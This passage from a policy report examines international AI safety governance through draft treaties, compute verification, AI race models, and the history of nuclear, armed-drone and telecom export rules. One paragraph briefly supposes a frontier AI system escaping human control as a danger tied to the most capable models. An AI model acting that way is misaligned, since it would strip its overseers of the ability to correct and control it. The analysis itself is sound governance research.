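MIRI's draft agreement would place the heaviest demands on buyers. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10²². Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. A bank that had never trained a model might have to move its servers into a building that foreign inspectors could enter. In return, its country could keep using existing AI and might receive access to shared infrastructure. Countries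 that refused would face export controls and possibly sanctions, and members could take further steps to disrupt a project heading for superintelligence. The agreement would rest on the combined power of the United States and China, regardless of who had sold AI to whom. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist.

All these plans need some way to check compliance. In the Oxford-led study *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after about five years of serious effort. In one scheme, states would install monitoring hardware in data centres and build a shared facility, checked by both sides, where they could test each other's claims without seeing each other's secrets.

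*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025), a working paper led by RAND researchers, describes six largely independent methods of checking compliance. One uses security features inside AI chips, two use devices attached to the chips, and the others rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. The methods that rely on people could start soon, but engineers have yet to build or properly test much of the hardware. A country that hosted large data centres would have to declare them and let the monitoring equipment in, even if all its AI came from abroad.

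### Persuasion, imitation and legitimacy

Governments sometimes adopt a norm when nobody is paying or threatening them. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) gives the standard account of how this happens. Committed campaigners, called norm entrepreneurs, first persuade a critical mass of governments, roughly a third of the world's states. Others then follow quickly because they want approval and do not want to stand out. Eventually, people take the norm for granted.

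The ban on anti-personnel landmines fits this pattern because the norm spread widely without the largest military powers. About 60 states supported the ban by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

Finnemore and Sikkink add that some states are critical, meaning that a norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. A landmine ban does some good in every country that adopts it, but a ban on training dangerous models would do very little if 120 countries joined and the United States and China stayed out. Imitation might therefore spread rules on police use of AI across much of the world, whereas a rule on building frontier models needs those two governments. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023) suggests an international body that could help with either kind of rule by setting safety standards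 and helping governments apply them.

People copy rules more readily when they think those rules are legitimate, which is a problem for rules that come with a product. If the US government asks a buyer to secure its data centre and also to remove its Huawei equipment, the buyer may reasonably wonder which demand is meant to protect American sales rather than the public. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) advises middle powers to be careful about entrusting their security to an AI stack they do not control, because American policy has been unpredictable.

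An agreement among the countries that develop frontier AI has its own legitimacy problem. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* notes that the gap between these countries and those that mainly use the technology can leave safety decisions to a few powerful actors. MIRI's draft would start with an executive council of two members. Trager and colleagues would reserve board seats for countries without frontier companies, which would probably make the rules easier to accept but slower to agree on.

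### How competing abroad could make AI less safe

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the classic model of an AI race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates and builds on it. Each team has a capability c, which is how fast it could develop powerful AI without precautions, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and disaster then occurs with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e measures how much a team minds losing to a rival, while a disaster leaves every team with 0.

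If the teams know one another's capabilities, the winner chooses

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team. If it were any more careful, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and e at 0.6, the winner chooses s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If e rises to 1, the chance of disaster rises to 70%. If the lead doubles while e stays at 0.6, the risk disappears. Adding teams tends to raise the risk, because the top two are usually closer together in a larger field.

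These results depend on the strong assumptions that one team wins everything, a disaster hurts all teams equally, and each team chooses its precautions only once. The model also has no customers, so competition for customers abroad would affect safety only by changing the number of teams, the size of the lead or the teams' hostility. Chip exports could create new teams, and bitter competition for markets could make existing teams more hostile. But foreign revenue could lengthen the leader's lead, which in this model makes everyone safer.

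Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that when a state races, its opponents become more likely to race too, so it may gain less of an advantage than it expects.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that divide their compute among customers, capability research and safety research. In one scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. Under a common rule on how much compute goes to capability research, the same progress takes 69 months and the risk falls to 4.1%. These numbers follow from assumptions that Gan chose for illustration, so they are not forecasts. The more useful result is that when one company slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partially,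 and the risk falls much less than under a rule that binds all three.

Gan's result supports agreements among builders, but it is weak evidence against selling abroad. In the model, compute used to serve customers can't be used for research, so a company serving customers in Brazil would have less left for the race. In reality, revenue from Brazil would also help the company buy more chips. Both models show how a race to the frontier could be dangerous, but they don't show that competing for customers would be.

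The number of data centres is a more direct concern. MIRI's *Summary* of its research on verification points out that if inspectors watch only the largest sites, cheats have a reason to spread training across many smaller ones. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will learn to do this with little loss of efficiency. Every new country with data centres would then give inspectors more places to check and another government to persuade.

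However, a country that wants a data centre may be able to buy one from another supplier, and a site with registered Nvidia chips would be easier to check than one with unregistered chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that if governments could verify how foreign buyers used the chips, they could replace some blanket export bans and allow American companies to sell more. Exports could make verification easier if suppliers installed the monitoring equipment before shipping, but would make it harder if governments tried to negotiate inspections only afterwards.

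### When dangerous capabilities spread

The best reply to the argument from concentration is that it may soon be out of date. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, expect authoritarian states to ignore any safety treaty, and note that the costs now keeping most countries and companies away from the frontier are changing rapidly. Scher and colleagues, who want a treaty, report that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. A single invention can also bring years of this progress at once. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by an estimated factor of 7.2.

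Controlling chips would not stop this progress. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that developers could still improve their models through better data and algorithms. MIRI's draft therefore also restricts some research, which may be its hardest provision to enforce. Scher and colleagues are somewhat reassured that few people have the necessary skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands.

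Open-weight models can spread capabilities even faster, and no later agreement can recall the ones already published.

Whether this defeats the argument depends on the kind of danger. Some dangers begin at a fixed level of capability, such as the level at which a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Cheaper training lets more people reach that level every year, so an agreement among a few builders can only delay the danger. The agreement fails if outsiders can train or download such a model before other countries join or defences improve.

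Other dangers, such as a system escaping human control, come mainly from the most capable system in existence. Cheaper training helps the leaders too, and they have the most chips, so the group at the frontier may stay small even while older capabilities become widely available. But if the leaders agree to stop advancing, everyone else catches up. The leaders would then have to bring the newcomers into the agreement or keep chips away from them.

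An agreement could still be useful even though good open-weight models exist. The companies that publish the best ones are mostly Chinese, so an agreement that included the Chinese government could cover their future releases.

The spread of capabilities also weakens the case for foreign deployment. Criminals who can download a dangerous model do not need an American cloud account, and selling American AI to their government will not stop them from downloading it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) mentions that strong export controls on chips and very strong security around model weights could instead preserve the American lead and make international cooperation unnecessary. That approach would require the United States to give up some foreign sales.

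## The history of nuclear and armed drone exports

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for trading a dangerous technology for promises of restraint. From the 1950s, the United States offered other countries reactors and fuel if they agreed not to use them for weapons and allowed inspections. It refused to sell armed drones to most buyers for years, while China and later Turkey sold to them. The two histories are mixed evidence for the value of AI exports. Supporters could cite them to argue that exporting a technology lets a country set rules for its use, and that refusing to sell loses both the customer and that influence. One reason the evidence is mixed is that some of the strictest nuclear conditions took hold where American companies sold little.

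### The nuclear bargain

At first the United States proposed that no country should control nuclear technology. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, written by a US government committee in 1946, called for an international authority that would own every plant able to make bomb material. The Soviet Union, which was working on its own bomb, rejected a revised version of the plan, as Cleary (2012) recounts in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*.

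In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed sharing the peaceful benefits of nuclear energy in exchange for letting an international agency hold nuclear material and carry out inspections. The United States later sent small research reactors and fuel to developing countries, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957. Critics blame the programme for giving sensitive technology to countries that later built weapons.

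The trade works only because a country can run a reactor without being able to make a bomb. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5% uranium-235, while weapons-grade uranium is about 90%. The same centrifuges can produce both, and enriching uranium to 20% takes most of the work needed to reach 90%. The other route to a bomb is reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used fuel. A country that buys its fuel abroad needs neither enrichment nor reprocessing.

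Before American companies can export reactors or fuel to a country, its government must sign an agreement under Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act. The law sets nine conditions (Arms Control Association, 2026). A buyer without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting, on all its nuclear material, not just what it bought from America. It needs American consent to enrich, reprocess or pass on what it received. If it explodes a nuclear device or breaks its IAEA agreement, the United States can demand the return of everything it supplied. The conditions also apply to any material the buyer produces with American equipment. The president can waive a condition, but Congress must then vote to approve the agreement.

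The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, turned this kind of bargain into a general rule. Countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and provides for "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge, and the nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. A member has the same duties whether it buys American reactors, Russian ones or none. The treaty does not mention enrichment, and the United States has traditionally neither accepted nor denied that Article IV includes a right to it.

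American presidents and others have since proposed guaranteed fuel supplies for countries that give up making their own. Cleary thinks these proposals attracted little interest because buying fuel on the open market was already a good option for most countries.

### Rival exporters agree on terms

In May 1974 India, which had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, exploded a nuclear device. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use the reactor for peaceful purposes, and it described the test as a peaceful explosion. The test showed how little a supplier could do once a buyer had the technology and reinterpreted its promise.

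The following year seven exporting countries began meeting in London to agree on common terms. They were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. France took part although it did not join the NPT until 1992. The countries published their guidelines in 1978, and the group became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It now has 48 members, including China, which joined in 2004.

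After 1974, most major suppliers gave nuclear assistance only to countries that joined nonproliferation agreements, a real example of the supplier agreement in the earlier bargaining model. Gibbons (2019), in *Supply to Deny*, argues that this made exports a powerful tool for persuading states to join the NPT. Indonesia, Japan and Egypt all joined partly to get Western nuclear technology. She advises the United States and its allies to rebuild a competitive nuclear industry, because suppliers that care less about proliferation could otherwise weaken the rules.

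Her article is probably the best historical support for the view that norms depend on foreign deployment. However, the effect she describes came from several suppliers setting the same condition and did not require one country to win most of the sales. Egypt is also a less clear example than her warning suggests. It now buys nuclear technology from Russia and China and has not accepted the Additional Protocol, a 1997 agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access. But Egypt had resisted American pressure to accept the protocol well before it signed its reactor contracts with Russia.

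The Suppliers Group's guidelines are not binding, and the group has also made exceptions to them. In 2008, at the request of the United States, it exempted India from the rule that buyers must accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities. The Bush administration had argued that nuclear cooperation would lead to sales of American reactors. According to the Arms Control Association, no American company has sold India one since. China kept building reactors in Pakistan after joining the group, claiming that earlier agreements covered them.

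### The fuel-making sales of the 1970s

While the London group was meeting, France and West Germany, both members, were selling the technology that most worried the others. France had agreed to supply reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan, and West Germany had agreed to sell Brazil an entire nuclear industry.

South Korea was secretly pursuing nuclear weapons when it signed its French contract in 1975. American officials put most of their pressure on Seoul, warning that the plant could endanger American financing for a power reactor and, more seriously, South Korea's wider relationship with the United States, which had about 40,000 troops there to protect it from the North. Canada, which was also negotiating a reactor sale, pressed Seoul too. Seoul cancelled the plant in January 1976.

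Pakistan was harder to persuade. Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, offered it attack aircraft in 1976 if it dropped its plant, and the United States later cut aid, but Pakistan refused to give in. France backed out of the sale in 1978, under American pressure and after tightening its own export policy. By then Pakistan was working on enrichment, using centrifuge designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands. It tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

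The German sale went ahead despite objections from the Ford and Carter administrations. In June 1975 West Germany agreed to supply Brazil with up to eight reactors, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. Brazil had reason to look beyond its American supplier, because in 1974 the US government had stopped guaranteeing fuel for many planned foreign reactors, including Brazilian ones. Allies faced a similar problem with Anthropic's models in June 2026. West Germany attached IAEA safeguards to the sale, and in 1977 it announced it would approve no further exports of reprocessing plants. Brazil eventually finished one of the eight reactors. The German enrichment method never became commercially useful, and the Brazilian navy developed centrifuges separately.

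Cleary, who studied these cases along with Iran, concludes that a country was most likely to give up fuel-making when its leaders considered their relationship with the United States vital and believed that fuel-making would threaten it. South Korea fits this pattern well. Pakistan feared India more than it feared losing American aid, and Brazil did not depend on American troops for its survival.

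The political scientist Matthew Kroenig argues in a Cato Institute text that countries relying on a superpower for protection are easier to dissuade from selling nuclear technology. The 1970s sales don't fit this pattern well. West Germany depended on American protection but went ahead with its sale, while France had its own nuclear weapons and withdrew from the Pakistani contract. A few exceptions don't disprove a general tendency, but they show that alliances did not give Washington control over what its allies sold.

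Iran shows how competition can weaken a supplier's terms before anyone signs a contract. In the mid-1970s the Shah planned a large nuclear programme that could have included six to eight American reactors. US negotiators wanted a veto over reprocessing and asked Iran to build any reprocessing plant jointly with other countries. Iran rejected both proposals in 1975. Some American officials worried that strict terms would send the Shah to less demanding suppliers, and Iran was already dealing with France and West Germany. In May 1976 the United States proposed that it could buy back the used fuel or, if it chose not to, let Iran reprocess the fuel under some conditions. The two countries had not signed an agreement when the 1979 revolution brought down the Shah.

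### Exports, alliances and threats

Exports were only one way Washington got countries to accept nuclear rules. Rebecca Davis Gibbons describes the others in her later book, *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022). According to Shaw's (2022) review, *Beyond Nonproliferation Hegemony*, she distinguishes low-cost diplomacy, such as embassy messages; high-cost diplomacy, such as direct requests between national leaders; inducements, such as peaceful nuclear assistance; and coercion, such as threats to withhold other aid. She finds that these tools work better on countries more deeply embedded in the American-led order, which includes much more than nuclear trade.

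Cuba is the clearest case in which the leverage did not come from trade. It was hostile to the United States and bought no American reactors, yet it joined the NPT in 2002. Gibbons attributes this to an apparent threat. John Bolton, then a State Department official, had made an unsubstantiated accusation that Cuba had a biological weapons programme, while the United States was moving towards war with Iraq.

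Gibbons considers coercion rare, but Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, disagrees in *Roundtable Review 15-35* (Craig, Amadae and colleagues, 2024). He points out that the United States and Canada suggested to Japan that it might lose nuclear supplies if it did not ratify the NPT, and that the United States also threatened Egypt and South Africa. He adds that an appeal from an American president can carry an implied threat.

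The Japanese case combines exports with coercion. Japan had built its energy plans around foreign nuclear technology, so a threat to withhold supplies was serious. This is how advocates say lock-in should work. But Canada joined the threat, and Japan also depended on the United States for its defence, so it is hard to say how much an American threat about fuel would have achieved alone.

Miller also questions the claim that the nuclear rules weaken when American presidents neglect them. He thinks Gibbons shows that Nixon and Reagan cared less about proliferation than other presidents did, but not that this made other countries less committed. In the same roundtable, Michal Onderco argues that Gibbons says too little about the treaty's other supporters, especially the European Union, which helped persuade countries to extend it indefinitely in 1995. If Miller and Onderco are right, the norm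 had more independent support than an account focused on American leverage suggests.

Exports probably mattered most for countries that wanted nuclear power and had no strong desire for a bomb. South Korea did want the bomb, and its alliance with the United States mattered more than exports. Sanctions seem to have been the least effective. They failed to stop Pakistan, and a 2017 Carnegie Endowment analysis notes that Washington has little desire to damage its alliances by punishing allies over civilian nuclear technology. It recommends offering them political, economic and military assistance instead. By 2017, other suppliers were also offering fuel services without the strict American requirements.

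### The Emirati and Saudi agreements

In 2009 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) signed a Section 123 agreement with the United States that permanently ruled out enrichment and reprocessing on its territory. These terms, which American officials and legislators came to call the "gold standard", were the strictest the United States had obtained in its history of nuclear cooperation. Less than two weeks after the agreement took effect, a South Korean consortium beat French and American-Japanese rivals to win a contract worth about $20 billion to build the UAE's first four reactors.

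The United States still had influence over the project through the supply chain, though it didn't win the main sale. The Korean reactor was based on American designs and used Westinghouse components, so the project needed US export approval. Washington might have similar influence over a foreign AI model that runs on Nvidia chips. The UAE also wanted good relations with Washington and had announced in 2008, before signing any agreement, that it would not enrich uranium. The agreement made this voluntary promise binding, but it doesn't prove that the United States could have obtained the same promise from an unwilling buyer.

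Few others have accepted such terms. Taiwan, which depends heavily on American military support, later agreed to them. Members of Congress expected Vietnam, Jordan, South Korea and Saudi Arabia to get weaker terms.

Meanwhile, American companies had lost most of the reactor market. According to the International Energy Agency, construction began on 52 reactors worldwide between 2017 and 2024, including 23 of Russian design and 25 of Chinese design. None of the 52 was an American export. Nearly all the Chinese-designed reactors were in China, so Russia was by far the largest exporter.

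Some international rules did not weaken during this long decline in American sales, as they should have if they depended on those sales. The Additional Protocol dates from 1997, and 144 countries had ratified one by 2026. The United States campaigned hard for it, so American influence certainly mattered, but it did not come from winning reactor contracts. A sceptic could reply that many of those countries have little nuclear industry and gave up almost nothing, or that the United States was still drawing on relationships from its years as a leading exporter.

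The agreement with Saudi Arabia is a more serious warning. Talks lasted over a decade and repeatedly stalled because Riyadh would not accept the Additional Protocol or give up enrichment. In July 2026 the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a deal without either condition. It provides for a two-year joint study, after which the countries could agree to enrichment in Saudi Arabia, initially up to 5% and possibly up to 20% after another study. In *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, Davenport (2026) notes that the United States has never supplied enrichment technology under such an agreement. She also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Saudi Arabia could pursue enrichment alone or with another partner after ten years if the study does not support it.

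In place of the Additional Protocol, a separate US-Saudi agreement gives IAEA inspectors short-notice access to sites covered by the two countries' cooperation. *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, notes that the agreement would not cover other Saudi nuclear facilities. This matters because Saudi leaders have said they would seek nuclear weapons if Iran acquired them. The IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, has nevertheless called the inspection terms satisfactory. The Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) says the deal will both "reinforce global nonproliferation standards" and strengthen America's competitive edge.

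On 8 December 2026 the Senate voted 50 to 49 against advancing a resolution to block the Saudi nuclear deal. Opponents of the resolution, including Jim Risch, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, argued that Riyadh would otherwise turn to China (Zengerle 2026, *US Senate narrowly rejects bid to stop Trump's Saudi nuclear deal*). Risch had said a year earlier that any Saudi agreement should meet the gold standard. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, when he was a senator, wrote a bill to require the conditions that the administration has now dropped.

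The deal was due to take effect on 14 December. AsiaOne's *US Senate turns away effort to reject Trump's nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026) explains that the two governments cannot carry it out until they exchange diplomatic notes confirming that they have met its requirements. President Trump also insists that Saudi Arabia first recognise Israel, which the text does not require. The Democrats, who won both houses of Congress in November, plan to return to the issue. The administration wants at least 20 new nuclear cooperation agreements by January 2029, and this one could serve as a model.

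This looks like a supplier giving up safety conditions to win a sale, which would be among the clearest evidence that competition can harm safety norms. Washington also wants a closer alliance with Riyadh, so commerce was not the only motive. But fear of China influenced the decision even though China had not supplied the technology. The Arms Control Association notes that neither Russia nor China has given Saudi Arabia enrichment equipment, and that since 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group has told its members to require the Additional Protocol or a comparable regional arrangement before supplying it. So while Washington held out, Saudi Arabia did not get an enrichment plant from anyone else. Making the sale may now weaken this shared requirement more than refusing to sell did.

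The sale may not benefit American companies. Saudi Arabia had already sought bids for its first two large reactors from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies. The new agreement favours "qualified suppliers", but the two governments can agree to include foreign companies among them.

### Armed drones

Armed drones came under export rules that governments had written for missiles. In 1987 seven industrial democracies founded the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal group, originally to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear warheads. Its strictest category covers unmanned systems able to carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. The American Reaper drone is well over both limits. Members are expected to refuse these exports by default, though each government makes its own decisions.

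The United States was stricter than the regime required. Until 2015 Britain was the only foreign country operating armed American drones. Washington even refused Jordan's request for an unarmed model designed for export. In February 2015 the State Department said it would consider more sales of armed drones if buyers agreed to use them in line with international law and accepted possible monitoring, but approvals remained rare.

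China, which was outside the regime, sold armed drones to countries that Washington had refused, including Iraq, Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, China delivered about 280 combat drones to 17 countries in the decade or so before 2023, while the United States delivered 12, all to Britain and France. Some buyers were unhappy with the Chinese drones. Jordan put its drones up for sale in 2019, and that year the Pentagon's inspector general reported that only one of Iraq's was fully fit for missions. The buyers would probably have preferred American drones, but having a Chinese alternative, even a mediocre one, removed much of Washington's bargaining power.

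Turkey became a supplier partly because it could not get armed drones from the United States either. Its Bayraktar TB2 carries only about 150 kilograms, so it falls below the regime's strictest category. Turkey sold it to Qatar, Ukraine, Azerbaijan and many others, and in 2022 the UAE, which had already bought Chinese drones, began receiving it too. In 2023 Saudi Arabia ordered the much larger Akinci, whose advertised range and payload both exceed the regime's limits. Turkey made all these sales as a member of the regime, which it joined in 1997.

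The US government also tried to set rules without controlling the market. In October 2016 it led a joint declaration on the export and use of armed drones. More than 50 countries eventually signed it, affirming that international law applies to armed drones and that exporters should consider a buyer's human rights record and be open about their sales. The declaration was about a page long and provided for no inspections or penalties. China and Israel, two of the most important exporters, did not sign, and later talks produced no binding standard.

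Washington then loosened its own rules. In July 2020 the Trump administration said it would treat large drones with top speeds below 800 kilometres an hour, including the Reaper, as if they belonged to the regime's less restricted category. It argued that the old standards gave countries outside the regime an unfair advantage. In September 2025 the State Department went further and began reviewing large military drones more like crewed aircraft than missiles. Reuters reported that the change could allow Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reapers.

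These events are good evidence that one supplier cannot stop a technology from spreading when others are willing to sell it, but much weaker evidence that American sales would have made buyers more careful. Saudi Arabia already had American combat aircraft, bombs and training when it went to war in Yemen in 2015. In August 2018 the Saudi-led coalition hit a school bus in an airstrike with an American-made bomb, killing dozens of children. Supplying the weapons gave Washington some influence, but it did not ensure that the buyer followed the laws of war. American drones might have come with better monitoring than Chinese ones, which would have had some value, but nobody can tell from this history how much it would have changed the way buyers used them.

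### Why the results differed

The nuclear exporters had a shared interest that the drone exporters lacked. The United States and the Soviet Union competed almost everywhere, but neither wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons, and both helped found the Nuclear Suppliers Group. China, however, stayed outside the group for decades and helped Pakistan's nuclear programme. China and Turkey had little to fear from armed drones in the hands of countries such as Jordan. China saw an open market for drones, and Turkey saw a way to gain customers and diplomatic friends.

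Enrichment is also harder to copy than a basic armed drone. Khan's theft shows that determined countries can get around export controls, but Pakistan still needed years of work and a network of foreign suppliers. A basic armed drone is built from engines, cameras and radio equipment that have many civilian uses. Canada suspended exports of the TB2's camera system in 2020, after reports that Azerbaijan was using the drones against Armenian forces. Turkey replaced the camera system with one of its own.

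Finally, the IAEA can inspect nuclear sites and report violations to the UN Security Council, though it can't punish anyone itself. No comparable body checks how countries use armed drones. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which compares five international security arrangements, also finds that verification matters. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union, though a party to it, ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. The agreements between Washington and Moscow to reduce their nuclear arsenals allowed inspections and did not depend on either side selling the other anything.

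Inspections can miss violations. An exiled Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, publicly exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, but inspectors gave other governments a way to investigate the claim. If a buyer of Chinese drones broke a promise about their use, no one would have the right to inspect.

These explanations fit the facts, but nuclear exports had all three advantages and drones had none, so comparing the two technologies cannot show which explanation mattered most. The countries' choices were also not independent, because events in India changed how exporters treated South Korea and Brazil. Historians tend to study the dramatic cases and give less attention to countries that never wanted a bomb or never asked for a drone, although those countries may be better evidence of how ordinary buyers behave. Even the success of the NPT is debatable. The number of nuclear-armed states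 has risen from five to nine since the treaty opened for signature. Many people feared there would be far more, but nobody knows how many there would have been without the treaty.

### What carries over to AI

AI chips resemble reactors more than drones. They are hard to copy, and inspectors could count them. They also go out of date quickly, so a buyer must keep returning to its supplier, as a reactor owner must for fuel. But a supplier can safely export a reactor to a country that has no enrichment plant, while the same AI chips that run a hospital assistant can also help train a dangerous model. A chip supplier would therefore also have to monitor how buyers used them.

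The Soviet Union already had a large arsenal when it joined the nuclear exporters, and it had little to gain from other countries acquiring one. China is trying to build its own advanced chips, so it would have less reason to join a group whose rules helped keep it behind. It might be more willing to agree to narrower conditions, such as protecting models that could help make biological weapons, because it would be among the victims of their misuse.

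AI models fit the nuclear precedent less well. In some ways, the developer of a closed model has more control over its customers than a reactor supplier had. An open-weight model is closer to a published centrifuge design that works on equipment people already own. The developer cannot take back published weights, whereas the United States can demand the return of uranium it supplied under Section 123.

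## The history of technical standards and rules tied to market access

Nuclear exporters attached rules to a product they were already selling. In telecommunications, companies and governments often agree on a specification first and then compete to sell equipment that follows it, so it is easier to tell whether influence over rules comes from sales or leads to them. Governments have also set rules for chemicals, personal data and now AI by controlling who may sell in their markets.

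### How a standards body decides

A Korean phone works on a Swedish-built network because both follow the same technical standards. Most of the standards for mobile networks come from the Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), a partnership of seven standards organisations from Europe, the United States, China, India, Japan and South Korea. Companies join through one of the seven and send engineers to working groups. Under 3GPP's procedures (3GPP, 2025), each group should try to reach consensus. If it can't, the chair can call a vote, and a proposal passes with 71% of the votes cast.

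Each member has one vote, but a large corporation can register its subsidiaries as separate members, and up to 16 of them can vote in the same ballot. A member that misses three face-to-face meetings in a row loses its vote. Both rules favour companies that can afford to keep sending people to meetings.

Chairs have a good deal of power because they decide when a group has reached consensus. Baron and Kanevskaia, in *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization*, add that some chairs can delay or even stall a discussion. They found that experience in these organisations was the best predictor of who would become a chair.

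Patents give companies a reason to spend money on developing standards. A patent is "essential" to a standard if nobody can build a compliant product without using the invention. Its owner can collect royalties from the whole industry, including competitors that sell far more equipment. Market size matters before and after the vote on a standard. Large sales pay for research and engineers beforehand, and a voluntary standard is worth little afterward unless manufacturers expect enough customers to buy products that use it.

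### How GSM spread

GSM, the digital system that most of the world's mobile phones used by the early 2000s, began as a plan for Europe's home market. European telephone administrations formed a group to design it in 1982. In 1987 the European Community reserved radio frequencies for it, and 15 operators from 13 countries signed a memorandum of understanding, promising to build their next networks to a common standard and open them in 1991. According to Ericsson's company history, *All agreed*, the commitment to a common standard created a market that manufacturers could plan for, and the opening date gave the project momentum. Operators signed ten contracts for network equipment in autumn 1988, and the first commercial networks were running by 1992 (Hillebrand, *Milestones of the GSM/UMTS Development*, 2007).

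The GSM standard was compulsory for anyone who wanted to take part in the European Union's digital mobile market (Iversen 2001, *Patenting and Voluntary Standards*). The operators also tried to use their combined buying power to get equipment makers to license essential patents free of charge within Europe and on fair terms elsewhere. The American company Motorola refused. It claimed to own between 24 and 30 essential patents, three times as many as its nearest rival, and it had little of the European market to lose. Some Europeans feared that Motorola would use its patents to take over the market. Motorola kept its right to charge, but royalties stayed low enough for GSM to compete, and the system spread.

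GSM then spread beyond Europe, where Telstra of Australia became the first operator to sign the memorandum in 1993. By 1996 there were 167 GSM networks in 94 countries, and by 2005 GSM had three-quarters of the world market, according to GSMA's *Our history*, a timeline from the operators' association. Even the United States, where operators could choose between competing systems, had 15 GSM networks by 1997. Temple (2007), in *GSM MoU The Commercial Strategy*, credits network equipment companies with leading the marketing drive abroad.

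Selling abroad helped GSM become a world standard, but Europe had written the standard and guaranteed it a home market before it had any foreign customers. The specifications ran to about 10,000 pages, partly so that newcomers and other countries could build the system without much help from its designers.

The GSM mobile phone standard is an imperfect guide to safety norms because it needed little outside enforcement. An operator that chose a different system gave up international roaming and a wide choice of cheap handsets. An AI developer gets no similar benefit from joining others in delaying models for safety testing, and may gain customers by releasing its model sooner.

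### WAPI

In 2003 China announced that wireless networking devices sold there would have to use its own security standard, WAPI, instead of the one that came with Wi-Fi. Dawson (2005), a representative of the American technology industry, told a US commission that the government gave the specification only to certain Chinese companies, and that foreign manufacturers had to work with one of them to sell in China. Chipmakers worried that this would force them to give valuable designs to competitors.

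Intel, Texas Instruments and Broadcom each announced it would stop selling the affected products in China after 31 May 2004, according to the Consortium Standards Bulletin (2019). In March 2004, the US secretaries of state and commerce and the US trade representative sent Beijing a joint letter, which Segal, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes as an implicit threat to take the matter to the World Trade Organization. China suspended the requirement indefinitely.

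This episode supports the argument for supplying technology. China tried to use its large and fast-growing market to impose a rule, but its computer makers needed American chips. Because several suppliers refused together, China could not turn to another. But the threat of a trade case also mattered, and nobody can say whether the chipmakers would have kept their word.

China then took WAPI to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In the 2006 vote, 22% of members supported it, while 86% supported the American-backed alternative, 802.11i, according to InformationWeek. China Economic Review's *Wireless standard rejected* puts support for WAPI slightly higher, at eight of 25 members. Many voters were concerned that China had kept the encryption method secret, a reasonable objection to a security standard. China had published the method by the time it resubmitted WAPI in 2009,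 and a majority supported it in a January 2010 ballot, according to the developers' site Linux Wireless. The American and British standards bodies still opposed it because it would develop separately from the main Wi-Fi standard. WAPI never displaced 802.11i.

The political scientist Scott Kennedy, quoted by Salon (2006), described China's experience up to then as an "overwhelming record of failure in standards development". The failures may still have had some commercial value, since the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *The Rise of China in Technology Standards* reports that home-grown standards helped Chinese companies bargain for lower royalties on foreign standards.

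### Huawei and 5G

Huawei worked inside the established standards organisations. Baron and Kanevskaia studied attendance at three of them: 3GPP, which writes mobile network standards; the group that writes Wi-Fi standards; and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which maintains the internet's basic protocols. They found that in recent years Huawei had sent more people to each than any other company, and that it was the first company to lead in all three. It had also recruited far more people with experience of standards work than its competitors had.

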